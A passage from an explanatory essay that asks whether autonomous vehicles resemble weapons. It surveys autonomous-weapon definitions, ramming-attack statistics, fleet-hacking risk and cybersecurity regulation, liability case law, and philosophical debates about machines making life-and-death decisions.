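The paragraph is not law. The chair called it a working characterization, and Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that it created no new obligations. The convention's members met in November but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, because the convention decides by consensus and the United States and Russia, among others, were opposed. They gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

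### Are the military definitions too broad?

The philosophers Björn Lundgren and Nathan Wood think that the Pentagon's and the United Nations' definitions of autonomous weapons are both too broad. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they write that the Pentagon's wording would cover a dog trained to attack, and perhaps even a human soldier, since both can select and engage targets. It would also cover a chatbot that picks out foreign users online and sends them propaganda. The United Nations text has a further problem, because a system built only to shoot down missiles is "capable of" killing if the debris lands on a town. They also think that the Pentagon's wording is too narrow in one respect, because a drone with a broken sensor cannot select targets and so falls outside the definition until someone repairs it.

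Their own base definition covers only machine-based weapon systems and depends on what a system can do "if properly functioning". They would add further terms for particular purposes, such as one specifying whether the system targets people or objects. The words "if properly functioning" keep broken drones within the definition, much as "is designed to" keeps a jammed pistol within the firearms statute.

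The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disagrees that the definition is too broad. Its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it, because all the later provisions build on this definition and would become narrower too. Lundgren and Wood accept that a definition can also be too narrow. They criticize an old British definition that required a system to understand "higher-level intent", which let the government declare that it had no autonomous weapons.

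The disagreement is about where to draw the line among military systems, and it offers little support for including robotaxis. The chatbot example depends on treating messages as attacks. If "weapon system" has its ordinary meaning, the Pentagon's definition excludes both the chatbot and a taxi. Still, leaving "weapon" undefined is a reason for caution, because the other words in these definitions describe a good deal of civilian software. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), notes that autonomous vehicles and autonomous weapons rely on very similar computer vision. Both must recognize objects and decide what to do about them.

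Lundgren and Wood also object to defining a weapon by the purpose of each deployment. Under that definition, an armed drone sent only to take photographs would stop being a weapon, but might become one again mid-flight if its commander changed the order. This gives arms control good reason to define weapons by design, while criminal courts can apply a use test because they judge one completed act.

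### Five cases

The table applies the four main definitions to the same cases. The car in the first four has no weapon fitted to it.

| Case | Deadly weapon (Model Penal Code) | Firearm or destructive device (federal law) | Autonomous weapon system (Pentagon) | Lethal autonomous weapon system (UN experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | No | No | No | No |
| Negligent crash by a human driver | Disputed | No | No | No |
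| Car that a driver aims at a person | Yes | No | No, a human chose the target | No, a human chose the target |
| Driverless car that hits someone it failed to detect | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Armed driverless vehicle | Its gun is | Its gun is, the vehicle is not | Yes, if software selects and engages targets | Yes, if software does so and can kill |

The parked car has the same mass as the others and could kill someone within a minute if a driver got in. If the capacity to kill were enough to make an object a weapon, the parked car would be one under criminal, firearms and military law.

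The car in the fourth row does not meet the military definitions, because it is not a weapon system and did not select a target. It crashed because its software did not register that anyone was there. The criminal column is less certain because of decisions like *Tyra*. A prosecutor could argue that a company that knowingly sent out cars with a dangerous fault was using them in a manner capable of killing. That argument would depend on what the company knew and did, and a bus company that sent out buses with bad brakes would face the same one.

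The last row depends on what the software controls. If an armored vehicle drives itself across a field while a soldier miles away aims and fires its gun, it is not an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition, because a person selects the target. If someone bolted the same gun to a fixed post and let software select targets and fire, the result would be an autonomous weapon system even though it could not drive.

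The table does not include the case of an insurgent who rams an autonomous car into a military gate. Lundgren and Wood describe that car as "being used as" an autonomous weapon system, and even that may be too strong. The insurgent picked the gate and the software only steered toward it, so the car is more like a guided missile than a machine that chooses its own targets. Real vehicle attacks raise other questions, which are better discussed alongside the precautions against them.

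### The objection from the victim

A natural objection is that these definitions make no difference to the victim, who is dead whether the killer was a robotaxi or a gunman. The family may not care what the engineers intended. On this view, design and use matter only to lawyers, and a government that cares about lives should regulate things according to how many people they can kill. This is the second half of premise 2, the claim about what governments ought to do. The definitions above don't refute it, because legislators could write new ones.

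Purpose matters because it affects which precautions work. A rifle that works as designed can kill the person it is aimed at, and making it more accurate or reliable makes it deadlier. Most of the protection therefore has to come from controlling who has the rifle and how they may use it. When a car kills a pedestrian, something has usually gone wrong with the car, the driver or the road, so improving all three can prevent deaths. Better sensors and brakes improve the car as well as making it safer, and Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries does not depend on screening its passengers.

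Testing requirements differ in the same way. The Pentagon's directive requires evidence that an autonomous weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries" and will complete its attacks as the commander intended, while a robotaxi's developer has to show that the car can cross a city without hitting anyone.

The reply has limits, however, because much of the directive would suit a robotaxi well: realistic testing, protection against tampering, retesting after software changes, and controls that trained operators can understand. These requirements address the risk that complicated software will do something nobody wanted, which exists whatever the machine is for. Guns also have safety catches, because they sometimes go off by accident. And if someone deliberately uses a car to attack a crowd, better brakes will not help unless the software can overrule the person in control, so access to the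 vehicle matters, as it does with a gun.

The reply therefore shows that the number of people a machine could kill is a poor guide to what the rules should require, but not that self-driving vehicles need only light regulation. A chemical plant, an airliner and a rifle can all kill, but a background check on the buyer, which makes some sense for a rifle, would do very little to prevent a valve leak at a chemical plant.

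## Vehicles used or hijacked as weapons

The weapons comparison is strongest when someone drives into people on purpose. Under a definition based on use, like the Model Penal Code's, the car is a deadly weapon during the attack. A newer worry is that a stranger could take over the software of one car, or thousands, and drive them into people remotely.

### The record of ramming attacks

Jenkins and Butterworth (2025), in *Update on Vehicle Rammings*, count 270 ramming attacks worldwide between 2013 and mid-2025, using a database kept at the Mineta Transportation Institute, a research center at San José State University. The attacks killed 480 people and injured 2,757. The United States had the most attacks (85, with 56 deaths), and China had the most deaths (163, in 20 attacks). One truck driver killed 86 people in Nice, France, on Bastille Day in 2016. The count leaves out some deliberate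 attacks, including those on people the attacker knew. The attacks it includes killed fewer than 40 people a year on average, while ordinary crashes kill more than a million people a year.

In every attack that Jenkins and Butterworth describe, a person was driving, nearly always an ordinary car, van or truck. These attacks are awkward for premise 3 of the weapons argument, which treats the licensed human as the restraint on the vehicle, because the human was the danger.

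Prosecutors have charged drivers with existing crimes. British prosecutors charged the man who drove into a crowd celebrating Liverpool's football title in 2025 with dangerous driving and causing grievous bodily harm with intent. In Los Angeles, a driver who tried to run down two Jewish worshippers in 2018 faced two counts of assault with a deadly weapon. But 96 of the 350 attackers in the full database, which goes back to 1964, died in their attacks, so the threat of prison cannot have mattered much to some of them.

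Cities have put up barriers against vehicle attacks. In the wealthier countries that Jenkins and Butterworth analyze most closely, about 29% of the attacks since 2013 were on public gatherings and pedestrian streets, but these caused 77% of the deaths. Barriers in such places can save many lives while protecting only a small part of a city. New Orleans was still replacing the barriers on Bourbon Street when a man drove a rented truck into New Year crowds there in 2025, killing 14 people.

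Attackers had rented the vehicle in several of the deadliest cases, so governments have also sought help from rental firms. Britain has had a voluntary security scheme for them since 2018. Jenkins and Butterworth think checks on who rents large vehicles can help but are difficult. One reason is probably that about three quarters of the attackers in these wealthier countries had no known motive or appeared mentally disturbed, so a search for known extremists would miss most of them.

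None of these measures brought cars under weapons law. Automation might make this kind of attack harder, since a passenger in a robotaxi cannot steer it into a crowd. An attacker would have to defeat the software or take control of it. German newspapers reported that automatic emergency braking had stopped the truck used in the 2016 attack on a Berlin Christmas market.

### The FBI's warning and the hijacked fleet

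In 2014 the Guardian obtained an internal FBI report on driverless cars. The Irish Times' *FBI warns driverless cars could be 'lethal weapons'*, a reprint of the Guardian's story, quotes the report's prediction that autonomy would open up "ways for a car to be more of a potential lethal weapon" than it already was. The misuse quoted from the report is fairly modest. Criminals could do things that need both hands or take their eyes off the road. The suggestion that terrorists might program car bombs to drive themselves came from the reporter. The FBI also expected driverless cars to reduce crashes involving emergency vehicles.

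According to the story, the FBI was concerned about single cars. A few years later, the Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Driverless Cars Could Become WMDs* warned that hostile actors could use a cyberattack to turn many vehicles into one coordinated mass attack. It reported that Elon Musk had called a fleetwide attack Tesla's "nightmare scenario". The federal definition of a weapon of mass destruction, however, covers bombs and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, not hijacked cars.

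The worry that someone could hijack a car remotely is realistic. In 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving it. Fiat Chrysler, the maker, then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep was not self-driving, and nobody is publicly known to have hurt anyone by hijacking a car this way.

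Cars of the same model run much the same software and get updates from the same company, so a weakness in one is usually a weakness in all of them. Someone who can exploit it in one car may be able to exploit it in thousands, from another country. A thief has to go to each car in person, and stealing a second takes about as much work as stealing the first.

A weakness shared by a whole fleet can make a mass hijacking far more likely without changing the average number of cars hijacked. Suppose a company runs 10,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being hijacked. If the attacks are independent, as thefts roughly are, the company will lose one car a year on average, and the chance of losing more than ten in a year is about 1 in 100 million. Now suppose the cars share one weakness, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone uses it to seize all of them. The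 average loss is still one car a year, but the chance of losing all 10,000 at once has risen from practically zero to 1 in 10,000.

Crash records don't measure the chance of a hijacking. Waymo's 271.3 million miles show only how its cars drive when nobody has taken them over. But a shared connection also makes repairs faster. A company can send a correction to every car within hours, whereas mechanics had to replace Takata's faulty airbag inflators one vehicle at a time.

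### Rules on vehicle cybersecurity

*UN Regulation No. 155* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, 2025), the main international rule, makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the permission many countries require before a vehicle design goes on sale. A manufacturer must first obtain a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a working system for managing cyber risks.

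The manufacturer must assess the risks to each vehicle type, protect against them and test the protections. The regulation lists threats the manufacturer has to consider, including forged software updates, software bugs and staff who abuse their access to the company's servers. The approval authority checks the documents, tests a vehicle and must refuse approval if the manufacturer's work is inadequate.

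After sale, the manufacturer must keep watching for attacks until no vehicle of that type remains in use, and report to the authority at least once a year. If it stops meeting the requirements, it can lose its approval. The European Union has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

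The regulation has two weak points. Approval depends mostly on whether the manufacturer has a sound process, not on whether the car reaches a measurable level of security. And only manufacturers can hold the approval. The regulation covers a taxi company that runs a fleet from its own servers only indirectly, through the manufacturer's duty to manage risks from its suppliers and service providers. This looks like a gap for robotaxis, since the operator may have more day-to-day control over the cars than the company that built them.

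The United States does not apply Regulation 155, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. The binding American rule restricts who can supply the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), a Commerce Department rule in effect since March 2025, bans automated driving software and certain communications hardware and software for connected vehicles if the supplier has close ties to China or Russia. The bureau justified the bans by saying that those governments could use the technology to collect sensitive data and manipulate cars remotely. The software ban starts with the 2027 model year and the main hardware ban with the 2030 model year.

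In June 2026 Polestar, a Swedish brand controlled by the Chinese group Geely, lost its authorization to sell new cars in the United States from the 2027 model year, according to Brown's *Polestar Barred from U.S. Market Under Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026). The connected-vehicle rule can also affect American brands. Ford asked for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026).

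The rule covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds, because the Bureau of Industry and Security found the supply chain for commercial vehicles too complex to include for now. Harckham's New York bill would apply to trucks of 10,000 pounds or more, so the rule leaves out almost every truck the bill would cover.

Congress may go further. On 3 December 2026 four members announced an agreement on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). The bill would ban, from January 2027, the import, manufacture or sale of vehicles primarily designed or made in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Neither chamber had passed it when IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026) appeared the next day. The bill's findings describe vehicles as "capable of being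 remotely accessed and controlled", but its sponsors spoke at least as much about jobs and Chinese subsidies. The ban would also not address any security weaknesses in American cars.

### Liability when a stranger takes control

If a hacker takes over a robotaxi and runs down a cyclist, the hacker is liable and probably also guilty of assault with a deadly weapon. Russell was guilty of that crime in California without ever being in the car. But the hacker may be abroad, unidentified or broke, so the cyclist's lawyer will turn to the companies that made and operate the car. Those companies will answer that a criminal caused the injury.

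American courts often accept that answer. A crime that comes between a defendant's carelessness and the injury can be a superseding cause, which frees the defendant from liability. But under the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, the crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that kind of crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

Whether someone who leaves a vehicle unsecured is liable for harm caused by those who take it depends on the facts. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who had left her key in the ignition was not liable to a man the thief injured. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court ruled against a company that had left a bulldozer unlocked overnight. Some young men started it, could not stop it and abandoned it, and it went through a house. The court thought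 that an unattended bulldozer would attract people like them and was far more dangerous than a car in their hands. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a federal appeals court in Washington allowed a claim over an unlocked truck because leaving it unlocked broke a traffic ordinance. That suggests a further use for binding cybersecurity rules, since a company that broke one would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

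Courts have ruled differently in terrorism cases. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the maker of the fertilizer in the bomb, and in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) a federal appeals court held that the bombers' crime was a superseding cause. But in 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims that Boeing should have designed cockpit doors that hijackers could not break through. Those cases settled before a jury decided the point. A hijacked robotaxi seems closer to the Boeing case than to the fertilizer case, because fertilizer has no safeguard to defeat, while a car's software, like a cockpit door, has to keep unauthorized people from taking control.

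Foreseeability should not be hard to prove now. The FBI raised the misuse of driverless cars in 2014, Fiat Chrysler recalled the Jeeps in 2015, and Regulation 155 lists the main threats. It will be harder to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. If a foreign intelligence service used a flaw that no competent engineer would have found, the company may not have been negligent, and the cyclist might recover nothing from it.

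European law protects victims better in some respects. Under the new EU product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. A manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes the victim because a third party's act helped cause the harm. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper, normally its owner, is generally not liable when someone uses the vehicle without permission, unless the keeper's own fault made that use possible.

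Car owners have found it hard to sue over weak security before anyone gets hurt. In *Flynn v. FCA* (2022), a federal appeals court in Chicago rejected a suit by Jeep owners who said they had overpaid for hackable cars. The court found they had no evidence of a financial loss. The difficulty of suing early is a good reason to impose security duties by regulation, since the first fleet hijacking could injure thousands of people.

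### Airliners as a precedent

The hijacked fleet gives some support to the weak reading of the weapons argument, that governments should control self-driving vehicles about as strictly as weapons. A company that can send commands to 10,000 cars could do harm on a scale that no ordinary car owner could. But weapons-style rules on who may buy or own each vehicle would not stop a hacker, who doesn't need to buy one. Hackers can also hijack connected cars that people drive, as the Jeep case showed, though the driver may still be able to brake.

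Airliners are a better model. Jenkins and Butterworth count 303 airline hijackings worldwide from 1968 to 1972. The United States began screening every passenger in January 1973, and hijackings fell steeply. Jenkins and Butterworth attribute the drop to better security and the growing risk to hijackers. After hijackers used airliners as weapons in September 2001, the government required stronger cockpit doors and took over passenger screening, but it did not put airliners under arms law.

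Airport security works partly because every passenger has to pass through a few gates. Ordinary rammings are hard to prevent because city streets have no such gates. A self-driving fleet has similar control points in the servers that send software updates and the centers from which staff assist the cars. Makers and operators can limit who has access to those systems, watch for intrusions, keep a way to bring every car to a safe stop and report attacks to a regulator. The right level of security depends on how many vehicles one intruder could reach. A firm that runs 5,000 taxis needs much stronger protection than one that runs five airport shuttles, even if each shuttle weighs twice as much as a taxi.

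## Autonomy: whether handing lethal decisions to a machine makes a car like a weapon

Premise 3 of the weapons argument is that software now controls the vehicle, so no licensed human restrains it. That is true of a robotaxi, though crash figures from city streets show no sign that software control makes the car more dangerous. But many people object to autonomous weapons because they think no machine should decide who dies, even if it decides well. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Autonomy*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2019) recounts that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the prospect "morally repugnant" in 2018. If the same objection applied to driverless cars, premise 3 would support the comparison with weapons even though legal definitions of weapons leave cars out.

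### An unavoidable collision

A case from Scheutz and Malle's *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* helps test the objection. An autonomous car is driving through a city when a person steps out from behind a parked truck, too close for the car to stop. If the car brakes in a straight line, it will probably kill the pedestrian. If it swerves right, it will bounce off the parked cars and probably still kill the pedestrian. If it swerves left, it may miss everyone or run into oncoming traffic.

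Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the pedestrian appears 12 meters ahead. If the software reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 meters per second squared, the car hits the pedestrian at about 40 km/h. By the higher published estimates, the risk of death at that speed is roughly 50%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the oncoming driver cannot stop in time, and that a head-on crash would give each of the three people in the two cars a 10% chance of dying. Swerving left would then cause 0.5 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.15 deaths on average, against 0.5 for braking. Software that minimizes expected deaths will swerve, putting at risk three people who had been safe.

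A cost function is a formula that scores a car's options. A company could leave it out and build a car that only tries to avoid crashes, but *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* points out that such a car has no way to choose when every path leads to casualties. The car would still do something, probably brake, so leaving this case out of the program also determines who bears the risk.

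### Acting for the right reasons

The best-known attempt to explain what is wrong with letting machines kill comes from three philosophers, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. One of their two objections runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone who decides to kill must do so for the right reasons. Reaching the right result is not enough.
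2. To act for the right reasons, a decision-maker must treat morally important facts, such as a person's suffering, as reasons.
3. A machine cannot treat anything as a reason, because it has no attitudes toward the facts it processes.
4. So there is something wrong with letting a machine decide to kill, even when it picks the same targets as a good soldier.

They support the first premise by imagining a soldier who is a sociopath. He does not enjoy hurting people, but he never treats the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. When his country is invaded, he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers. He never attacks civilians or uses excessive force. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war, and since his conduct is correct, the unease must be about his reasons. An autonomous weapon also does not treat harm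 to someone as a reason against an act.

Purves and colleagues treat this as a serious objection to autonomous weapons, but one that much better performance could outweigh. They accept, for instance, that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be better in one respect than an ordinary mine, even though it would select its victims and an ordinary mine does not. This concession matters for cars because the main argument for automating them is that fewer people will die.

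Their other objection is that no set of rules can capture moral judgment, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes get moral questions wrong. This seems weaker, since much current software learns from examples instead of following written rules. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* adds that a military robot would be useful only if it could already make the distinctions human soldiers make, such as between friend and foe. Making these distinctions would not show that the robot cares about them, so the objection about reasons would remain.

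The premise that killing requires the right reasons is more open to dispute. Just war theory, the tradition about when and how it is right to fight, has usually required good intentions of the leaders who start a war. Purves and colleagues extend the requirement to every soldier. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, replies that the chain of command places responsibility on commanders, and that armies want machines without moral feelings, so the likeness to a sociopath is intended. These arguments are not enough, because people still care about a police officer's motives on duty, as Purves and colleagues note, and an army's wanting something does not make it acceptable.

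Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it is worse for a soldier to be killed by an autonomous weapon than by a person. They ask whether worries about these weapons differ from those about long-distance weapons that people guide. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates, for instance, may never think about who is there. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges the arguments that condemn autonomous weapons for not being human, including the claim that a combatant must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice before using lethal force.

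Whether or not the argument works for weapons, it seems to apply to collisions. Software that weighs 0.15 deaths against 0.5 is as unmoved as the sociopathic soldier. Purves and colleagues saw that this was a problem, since most people welcome driverless cars, and gave two answers. Cars are meant to carry people safely, not to kill, and they rarely make lethal decisions, whereas weapons make them all the time. Purves and colleagues would not be very troubled if these answers failed, because they think any artificial intelligence that makes life-and-death decisions should meet a high standard, which perhaps none can.

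That fallback would make driverless cars suspect, but it would not make them weapons. Suppose the sociopath leaves the army and drives a city bus, with a perfect safety record. Some passengers might be uncomfortable if they found out, but far fewer people would object to his driving a bus than to his being a soldier, and nobody would say that his character made the bus a weapon. This difference suggests that much of the unease about the soldier is about his job being to kill.

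### Dombrovszki's charge of bias

Dombrovszki thinks that attempts to separate autonomous vehicles from autonomous weapons fail, because almost every objection to the weapons applies equally to the vehicles. Yet philosophers treat the objections as problems to solve when they discuss cars, and as grounds for a ban when they discuss weapons. He argues that without a morally relevant difference, this is bias, and people should either welcome both technologies or reject both, though he does not say which. A supporter of the weapons comparison could use the argument against cars, but an arms manufacturer could use it just as well in favor of weapons.

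In his first comparison, on malfunction and hacking, he argues that cars may even be worse, because autonomous weapons would operate in militarized zones, where a fault would mostly hurt combatants, while a faulty car could hit a crowd. But wars often reach towns, and later in the same article Dombrovszki himself imagines an autonomous weapon destroying a village of civilians by mistake. Faults are also easier to guard against in cars. Designers can make a car slow down whenever its sensors disagree, with little harm beyond a delay, but an enemy could easily disable a weapon that held its fire whenever it was uncertain.

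In the laws of war, discrimination means telling combatants from civilians. Dombrovszki doubts that city driving is any easier than this, because the software must read a police officer's hand signals, allow for drivers who break the rules, and expect pedestrians where they should not be. He may be right about the difficulty, but weapons and cars use classifications differently. A weapon uses them to decide whom to attack, so a wrong label can get someone killed. A car should avoid hitting anyone, so a wrong label matters mainly because it can lead to a wrong prediction about where someone will go.

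Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe fits this description. According to the federal report that Chesterman cites, Uber's software classed her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. The right response to all three was to avoid her. The system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary, but Uber had disabled that function to prevent erratic driving.

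An enemy also has reasons to deceive a weapon, while pedestrians rarely disguise themselves. Dombrovszki answers that both sides in a war want a clear line between fighters and civilians. But he also mentions guerrillas who fight without uniforms, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

Dombrovszki responds directly to Purves and colleagues on acting for reasons. Against the point about frequency, he says that only accidental killings of civilians should count, because combatants are legitimate targets, and that on this measure cars and weapons differ only slightly. But the sociopathic soldier also kills only legitimate targets, and the example is meant to show that this is still wrong in some way. Against the point about purpose, he says that a weapon in a just war serves to protect civilians and restore peace. But that is the purpose of the war. The weapon serves it by killing people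 or threatening to, whereas a taxi could do all its work without harming anyone.

### Delegation and moral judgment

According to a more recent argument about both technologies, people owe it to one another not to hand decisions about harming others to something that cannot care whether it decides correctly. The reasoning is that deciding whether to harm someone ought to be difficult, and whoever decides should be able to see what is at stake, weigh it and want to get it right. A just society depends on its members having this capacity, which is why nobody would appoint a psychopath as a judge. On this view, delegating such decisions to a machine is wrong even if it makes good ones.

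This argument captures something that the sociopathic soldier case misses, because it places the wrong with the people who hand over the decision. But it gives only one reason among several. If software prevents many deaths, it would be perverse to accept more deaths so that a person can agonize over each one. The comparison with a judge also fits driving poorly. A judge has weeks to reflect, while a driver who sees a pedestrian 12 meters ahead has under a second and mostly reacts by reflex, so automating that moment removes very little moral judgment.

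The same line of thought gives a reason to distinguish cars from weapons. Software in a car should try to reduce harm to everyone, whereas a weapon may attack only people who have made themselves liable to attack. The two machines therefore need different moral rules, even if delegating either task is troubling.

### Aiming at people and avoiding them

The philosopher Patrick Lin (2016) argues in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* that a program designed to choose one collision over another closely resembles a targeting algorithm, even though weapons are aimed at people and cars are designed to avoid them. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, software that minimizes deaths will steer into the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, and so penalize that rider for taking precautions.

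Lin has a point about that kind of program. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, describes autonomous weapons as comparing sensor data with stored profiles of targets. A cost function that scores helmets also sorts people by profile. But a weapon built to target people has failed if a person escapes it, whereas the car's designers want the pedestrian in the collision case to jump clear. Lin's comparison holds for one part of the car's software, which lawmakers can restrict without banning the car. A German ethics commission proposed forbidding any distinction by personal features such as age, and Germany put a similar rule into its road traffic law in 2021.

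Philosophers also distinguish harm that someone uses as a means from harm that is a side effect, and generally regard the first as harder to justify. Scheutz and Malle tested whether ordinary people apply the distinction to machines. They told 199 online participants about four miners on a runaway train. A repairman, or a repair robot, could divert it onto a side track where it would hit and kill a fifth miner. The fifth miner's death is a means here, because hitting him would slow the train and save the four. About 36% of participants thought it wrong to divert the train and 16% thought it wrong not to, with no difference between the human and the robot.

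In an earlier study that presented the death as a side effect, 49% condemned the human who diverted the train but only 13% condemned the robot. People may therefore forgive a robot for a side effect more readily than for using someone as a means. Scheutz and Malle warn that the earlier story was ambiguous and that the later one put more stress on saving lives, so the wording may explain the change in results. Surveys also measure only what people think, which may not be right.

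In the collision case, harm to the people in the oncoming car would be a side effect. Hitting them does not help save the pedestrian, and the swerve would work better if their lane were empty. By contrast, a weapon that targets people does its job only by harming them. The distinction is less useful for other weapons, such as ships' guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles and need not harm anyone. Those guns are still weapons because their makers built them to destroy things, but Chesterman notes that such defensive systems cause less concern.

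### Shared benefits and rare dilemmas

People at risk from driverless cars can also benefit from them. A pedestrian who never rides in one is still safer if the cars crash less often than human drivers do, while an enemy soldier gains nothing from a weapon that is targeting him. This difference doesn't hold for civilians near the target, who would benefit from a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. It also depends on whether the vehicles are in fact safer. Waymo's record suggests that pedestrians in its cities do benefit, but nobody can yet say the same of people who share a highway with driverless trucks.

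Even where self-driving cars reduce deaths overall, some people whom a drunk driver would have killed will live, and a smaller number who would have been safe among human drivers will die because of a software error. The families of those who die could fairly say that the lower average is no comfort. The same objection applies to other safety measures, such as airbags, which have saved many lives but killed some people who would have survived without them.

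The remaining difference is that cars rarely face a real dilemma, whereas every engagement by a weapon that targets people involves a decision about someone's life. Manufacturers rarely discuss such dilemmas. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) cites a review of company reports that found no mention of trolley problems, which are forced choices between lives. Waymo's cars had about three crashes involving serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, so cases in which a serious injury was unavoidable cannot have been much more common.

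Although such choices are rare, a car that could face one must have some response to it, as *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, expects automated vehicles to crash occasionally even when every part works perfectly. If it is wrong for a machine to decide who dies, it is wrong however rarely it happens, and Dombrovszki fairly complains that Purves and colleagues never say how many such decisions are too many.

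Self-driving cars constantly make smaller choices about risk, however. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) gives the examples of a car's position in its lane and the room it leaves a pedestrian. A car that moves left to give a cyclist more space shifts a little risk from the cyclist to oncoming traffic. Human drivers do this on every trip. If distributing risk this way made a machine like a weapon, human-driven cars would be like weapons too, so these choices cannot support premise 3.

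### Responsibility for decisions made in advance

Automation changes when the decision is made. A driver who swerves the wrong way in a panic has usually committed no crime, because there was no time to think. Lin argues that the programmer and the manufacturer do not have that excuse, since they decide the car's response long before any emergency. The law professors Anderson and Waxman (2015) make the same point about both weapons and cars in *Similar Ethical Dilemmas for Autonomous Weapon Systems and Autonomous Self-Driving Cars*. Their example is a car that must either hit a school bus or drive into a wall. American tort law does not require a human driver to choose the wall, but a company could program a car to do so.

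This raises the question of whether the software should protect the car's occupants or other people. Lin imagines a car on a cliff road, with one person inside, that meets a school bus carrying 28 children and a driver. If a collision would kill each of the 30 people involved with a probability of one in three, the expected toll is 10 deaths, compared with one if the car goes over the cliff. Many people approve of such a sacrifice in surveys, but would not buy a car programmed to make it. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated version of the original paper, describes six such surveys, with 1,928 participants. The choice is easier when nobody is aboard. Nuro, which makes delivery robots, has said that such a vehicle can put people's safety before its contents.

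Soldiers and police officers can face similar questions about whose safety comes first, so Anderson and Waxman are right that the dilemma is not unique to weapons. They expect self-driving cars to influence weapons, and think people who have come to trust the cars may demand similar technology to reduce the harms of war. Lin (2014), in *What Google Cars Can Learn From Killer Robots*, adds that both technologies grew out of military funding. A car called Stanley, for example, won a Pentagon-sponsored desert race in 2005. But military origins don't make a technology a weapon, since satellite navigation also began as a military project. Lin's warning against staying silent about ethical problems is more useful. In a 2009 survey of 25 leading figures in robotics, 60% expected no social, ethical or moral problems from drones.

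Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons also share the problem of whether anyone can be responsible for what the machine does. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. He reasoned that punishing the machine would be pointless, that its programmers could not foresee what a learning system would do, and that the commander who sent it out might understand it even less. He concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons. Dombrovszki replies that self-driving cars have the same gap, with the manufacturer and the owner in place of the programmer and the commander, yet hardly anyone wants to ban them for it. This is the strongest support for his charge of bias.

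But the responsibility gap may be narrower than Sparrow thought, at least for cars. Herzberg's death involved a learning system, yet investigators could still examine decisions that people had made. Uber had turned off the emergency braking and relied on a backup driver whom the system was not designed to alert. There will be harder cases, in which everyone was careful and the software failed in a way nobody predicted, and then there may be no one to blame. Even so, the law can require someone who did nothing wrong to pay compensation for a crash.

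Chesterman treats driverless cars mainly as a risk to manage, and thinks the law may come to see their traffic violations as errors to debug. With autonomous weapons, the question is whether anyone should delegate the decision to kill at all, and money does not settle that. He compares these weapons to mercenaries, since states generally accept that they cannot escape responsibility for some functions, above all the use of lethal force, by handing them to outsiders. Driving has never been such a function, because people have always hired others to drive them, and licensing taxis is quite different from letting soldiers kill for hire.

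The International Committee of the Red Cross drew a similar line in 2018. It said that what matters in a weapon is autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, and that autonomy in movement or navigation was not relevant to the treaty talks. A driverless car has autonomy only in movement and navigation. So do aircraft that land themselves, one of Anderson and Waxman's examples of machines that already make decisions with lives at stake. Passengers can reasonably ask who answers for a landing system's mistakes without thinking that the system is a weapon.

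## Dangerous instrumentality: owner liability for things dangerous in operation

The law can make a car's owner pay for a crash even if the owner did nothing careless. Florida has held owners liable for other people's bad driving since 1920, and its courts justified the rule by grouping cars with loaded guns and explosives. This is probably the closest American tort law has come to the weapons comparison.

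### The cashier and the company car

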